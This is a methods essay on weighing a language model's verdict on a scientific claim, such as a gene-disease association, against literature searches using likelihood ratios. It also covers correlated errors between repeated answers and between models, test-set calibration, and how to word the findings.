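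There is a strong case for using an exact query instead of a language model when the question is only whether an identifier appears in a file. For example, a program can check whether a results table contains gene G by searching the gene column for G's identifier and counting the matches. Fu and colleagues note that a simple program could solve all their tasks by comparing the two versions, even though the language models struggled. Min and colleagues used exact text matching, not a model's judgement, to confirm that the phrases in their real documents were absent. Neither study compared a model with a database query on scientific claims.

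Because genes have several names, the query should use a stable identifier or include the synonyms. A model can suggest synonyms or write the query, as long as a program runs it. The meaning of the result depends on what the table lists. If it lists every gene the study tested, zero matches show that the study didn't test G. If it lists only significant associations, zero matches could also mean that the study tested G and found no significant association.

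## How to combine the evidence on one claim

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether gene G is associated with disease D, gets a "yes", and then searches the literature. The likelihood ratio, which Sober used to measure the strength of evidence, puts both results on the same scale:

likelihood ratio = p(result | claim true) ÷ p(result | claim false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If the claim has probability p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives the new odds, and the new probability is new odds ÷ (1 + new odds).

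*Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004), a short guide for doctors, cites a study in which 28.4% of patients with obstructive airway disease had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for at least 40 years, compared with 1.4% of patients without it. The ratio is about 20, so learning that a patient has smoked this much raises the probability of disease from 10% to 69%. Ratios above 10 or below 0.1 usually count as strong evidence.

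### A complete check

In the earlier base-rate example, the model output "yes" for 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, so a "yes" has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. A "yes" therefore raises the probability for gene G from 5% to 7%.

The next step is to add the search result. If the search never finds apparent support for a false claim, an empty result has a likelihood ratio of 1 minus the search's sensitivity.

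| What happens after the "yes" | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an association |
|---|---|---|
| The search fails to run | 1 | 7% |
| A search with a sensitivity of 0.9 finds no support | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| A search with a sensitivity of 0.2 finds no support | 0.8 | 6% |

The search may also return a paper that names both G and D but fails the source-support test, perhaps because G was measured only as a routine control. Such a paper supports the claim, even weakly, only if the search returns papers like it more often for true claims than for false ones. The next table gives invented figures for 100 true claims and 100 false ones.

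| What the search returns | Thorough search, true claims | Thorough search, false claims | Weak search, true claims | Weak search, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source that supports the claim | 90 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Only papers that name both G and D | 6 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Nothing | 4 | 70 | 40 | 70 |

With the thorough search, a paper that only names both has a ratio of 6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 and lowers the probability from 7% to 1.6%. If the association were real, this search would probably have found a study that reports it. With the weak search, the ratio is 40 ÷ 30 = 1.3, and the same paper raises the probability to about 10%. Deeks and Altman warn that forcing results into two categories can discard information, and here it would hide the difference between the two searches.

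The zeros in the top row are unrealistic because they would make any supporting source conclusive. If the thorough search also found apparent support for 5% of false claims, a supporting source would have a ratio of 18 and raise the probability that the claim is true from 7% to 59%.

### Whether a model can do the weighing

A researcher could instead give the model all the findings and ask for an overall probability. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this with biological hypotheses, a third of them about published genetic associations. The models saw up to 16 experimental results related to a hypothesis and estimated the probability that it was true.

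Half of the hypotheses were true, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not get significantly better Brier scores than they would have by always answering 50%. They could rank true hypotheses above false ones to some extent, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75, but their probabilities were generally too low. Telling models to start from 50% improved calibration slightly but made the ranking worse.

A wrong starting point doesn't explain all of the models' errors. Igoe and colleagues also found that the models changed their estimates more in response to new results than the outcomes justified. The order of the results affected the estimates too, whereas multiplying ratios gives the same answer in any order. It therefore seems better to have the model extract what each source reports and to do the arithmetic separately.

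### Signals that repeat each other

Multiplying ratios is only valid if the results are independent among true claims and also among false ones. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, performed in sequence, call this a strong assumption. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes what happens when two tests tend to agree: the second is more likely to detect a disease that the first detected, and less likely to detect one that the first missed. The general rule is

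ratio of A and B together = ratio of A × ratio of B among claims with result A

Suppose the model answers "yes" ten times in a row. If every "yes" had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 regardless of the earlier answers, the ten together would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability from 5% to 75%. But if the model always repeats its first answer, each later "yes" has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at the 7% it reached after the first.

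All ten answers come from the same weights, so a misleading association can affect every one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 additional samples. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights. These repeated errors were about as common in large models as in small ones, or slightly more common, while inconsistent errors were much rarer in large models.

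On hard questions, a model can often repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and some questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct.

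Written reasoning reduced the corresponding error rate for GPT-4.1-mini from 39% to 28% in Ding's data. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares answers from the same weights with and without reasoning, and finds that reasoning makes the remaining errors more consistent.

### When the same model reads the sources

If a model judges the retrieved text itself, the search result is not independent of the model's first answer. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge claims repeatedly without evidence, then gave them evidence. Accurate evidence corrected a model in only 25% to 44% of the cases where it had consistently been wrong, depending on the model. Altered evidence misled it in 28% to 70% of the cases where it had consistently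 been right.

The models included small and older ones such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini. Prior beliefs affect some models' answers much less, at least in formal logic. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell from 82% to 35% when the logical answer conflicted with intuition, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell only from 100% to 99%.

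How the model judges a claim can also affect what evidence the search finds. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had Llama 3.1 write supporting, refuting or neutral texts about claims, which a fact-checking system used to retrieve evidence. About half of the evidence retrieved with each kind of text was unique to that kind, though the final verdicts remained stable. The model sometimes refused to write a supporting text for a claim it judged false.

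If the model has already answered "yes" for gene G, its judgement that a passage supports the association may partly reflect that answer. A person who reads the passage without knowing the model's answer provides a more independent check.

### When different models agree

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so asking a second one may not get around this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% of the time on the other (349 models). If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models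 came from the same company.

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same claims, which the correlation ρ between their errors measures. For n models with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent models is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimated ρ for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they judged which of two replies was better. On 400 pairs, the models were 91% to 93% accurate, and ρ was 0.56. The three therefore provided as much information as about 1.4 independent models (3 ÷ 2.12). This number describes how uncertain their average verdict is and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

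In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. The effective number of independent votes was about 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimous agreement was still informative, because the majority was right on only 72% of all items.

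Results from other tasks are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Shared training data is a plausible cause, but these comparisons don't isolate it. Wrongly labelled questions can also make several models appear to share an error. Some errors differ between models. Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. A second model can therefore catch some mistakes that asking the first model repeatedly would miss.

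Suppose a second model has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first and also accepts the claim about gene G. If the two models' errors were independent, the probability that the claim is true would rise from 7% to 11%. If the second model accepts 90% of the false claims that the first accepted, and 43 of the 45 true ones, the probability rises only to 7.7%. When nobody has measured the overlap, a cautious option is to count only one of the two results. *Honey authenticity*, which discusses how to report laboratory tests of honey, suggests this for strongly correlated findings.

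### Measuring a checker on known claims

The ratios have to come from claims whose answers the researcher already knows. Suppose the test set has 50 true and 50 false claims. Deeks and Altman note that confidence intervals for likelihood ratios work like those for risk ratios. If a result occurs for a of the 50 true claims and b of the 50 false ones, the 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by k to the ratio multiplied by k, where

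k = e^(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/50 + 1/b − 1/50))

| Result | True claims | False claims | Ratio | 95% interval | Probability, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model says "yes" | 45 | 30 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 6% to 9% |
| The model says "no" | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.61 | 0.5% to 3.1% |
| The search finds no support | 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.23 | 0.2% to 1.2% |

A set of 100 claims is enough to show that this model's "yes" is weak evidence, but it leaves more doubt about a checker that appears excellent. If a checker rejects all 50 false claims, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate extends to 7%. At that rate and a sensitivity of 0.9, only 40% of its "yes" answers would be right on a list where 5% of claims are true.

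Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adjust for small samples by adding one success and one failure, so 50 out of 50 becomes 51 out of 52. They also use a formula that estimates the share of true claims on a list from the share that the model accepts:

share true = (share accepted + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The model in the example accepts 615 of the 1,000 candidates, so the estimate is (0.615 + 0.4 − 1) ÷ 0.3 = 5%, which is correct. If the researcher had estimated the specificity as 0.45 instead of 0.4, the estimate would be 19%. With 50 false claims, the interval for specificity is about 28% to 54%, so this test set is far too small to estimate the starting probability. When true claims are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so it makes sense to include more false claims than true ones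 in the test set.

The test claims also need to resemble the claims on the list. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch can introduce bias that the paper's diagnostics wouldn't detect. Testing a model on famous associations makes its sensitivity look too high if the list contains obscure ones. A search will look perfect if the known associations used to test it come from the same database the researcher will search.

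A larger set of known claims can also solve the problem of dependence. Fanshawe and colleagues point out that if a study can evaluate a fixed sequence of tests as a whole, the analysis is similar to that for a single test. The researcher can run the entire check on the known claims and count how often the result "yes, then no support found" occurs among the true claims and among the false ones. The ratio of those two rates already accounts for any dependence between the model's answer and the search result.

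### How to word the result

A report on gene G should say which sources the researcher searched, what period they cover and what they leave out. The details in these examples are invented.

| Result | Wording |
|---|---|
| Supported | "A 2023 study of 40,000 Europeans reports that variants of G raise the risk of D. We found no replication in PubMed abstracts published up to September 2026 and did not search for studies in other populations." |
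| Contradicted | "A 2024 study of 300,000 Europeans estimates that common variants of G change the risk of D by −3% to +3%. It did not cover rare variants or other populations." |
| Papers name both but report no result | "Three PubMed abstracts from 2000 to September 2026 mention G and D. We read the full papers, and none reports whether the two are associated. We did not search other databases." |
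| Searched for and not found | "On 6 October 2026, we searched PubMed abstracts from 2000 to September 2026 for D with G and its two older names. We found no paper on both. We did not search full texts or supplementary tables." |
| Not checked | "We have not checked this claim. Our PubMed query for 2000 to September 2026 timed out, and we searched nothing else." |

The model's own answer belongs in a separate sentence that also gives the model's test results, such as "Without searching, the model answered yes, as it did for 30 of 50 claims known to be false."

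If the report gives a probability, it should also state the starting probability and the combined ratio. Assuming independence, the "yes" and the empty thorough search in the example have a combined ratio of 0.15, which lowers 5% to 0.8%. A reader who starts from 30% instead can apply the same ratio and get 6%.
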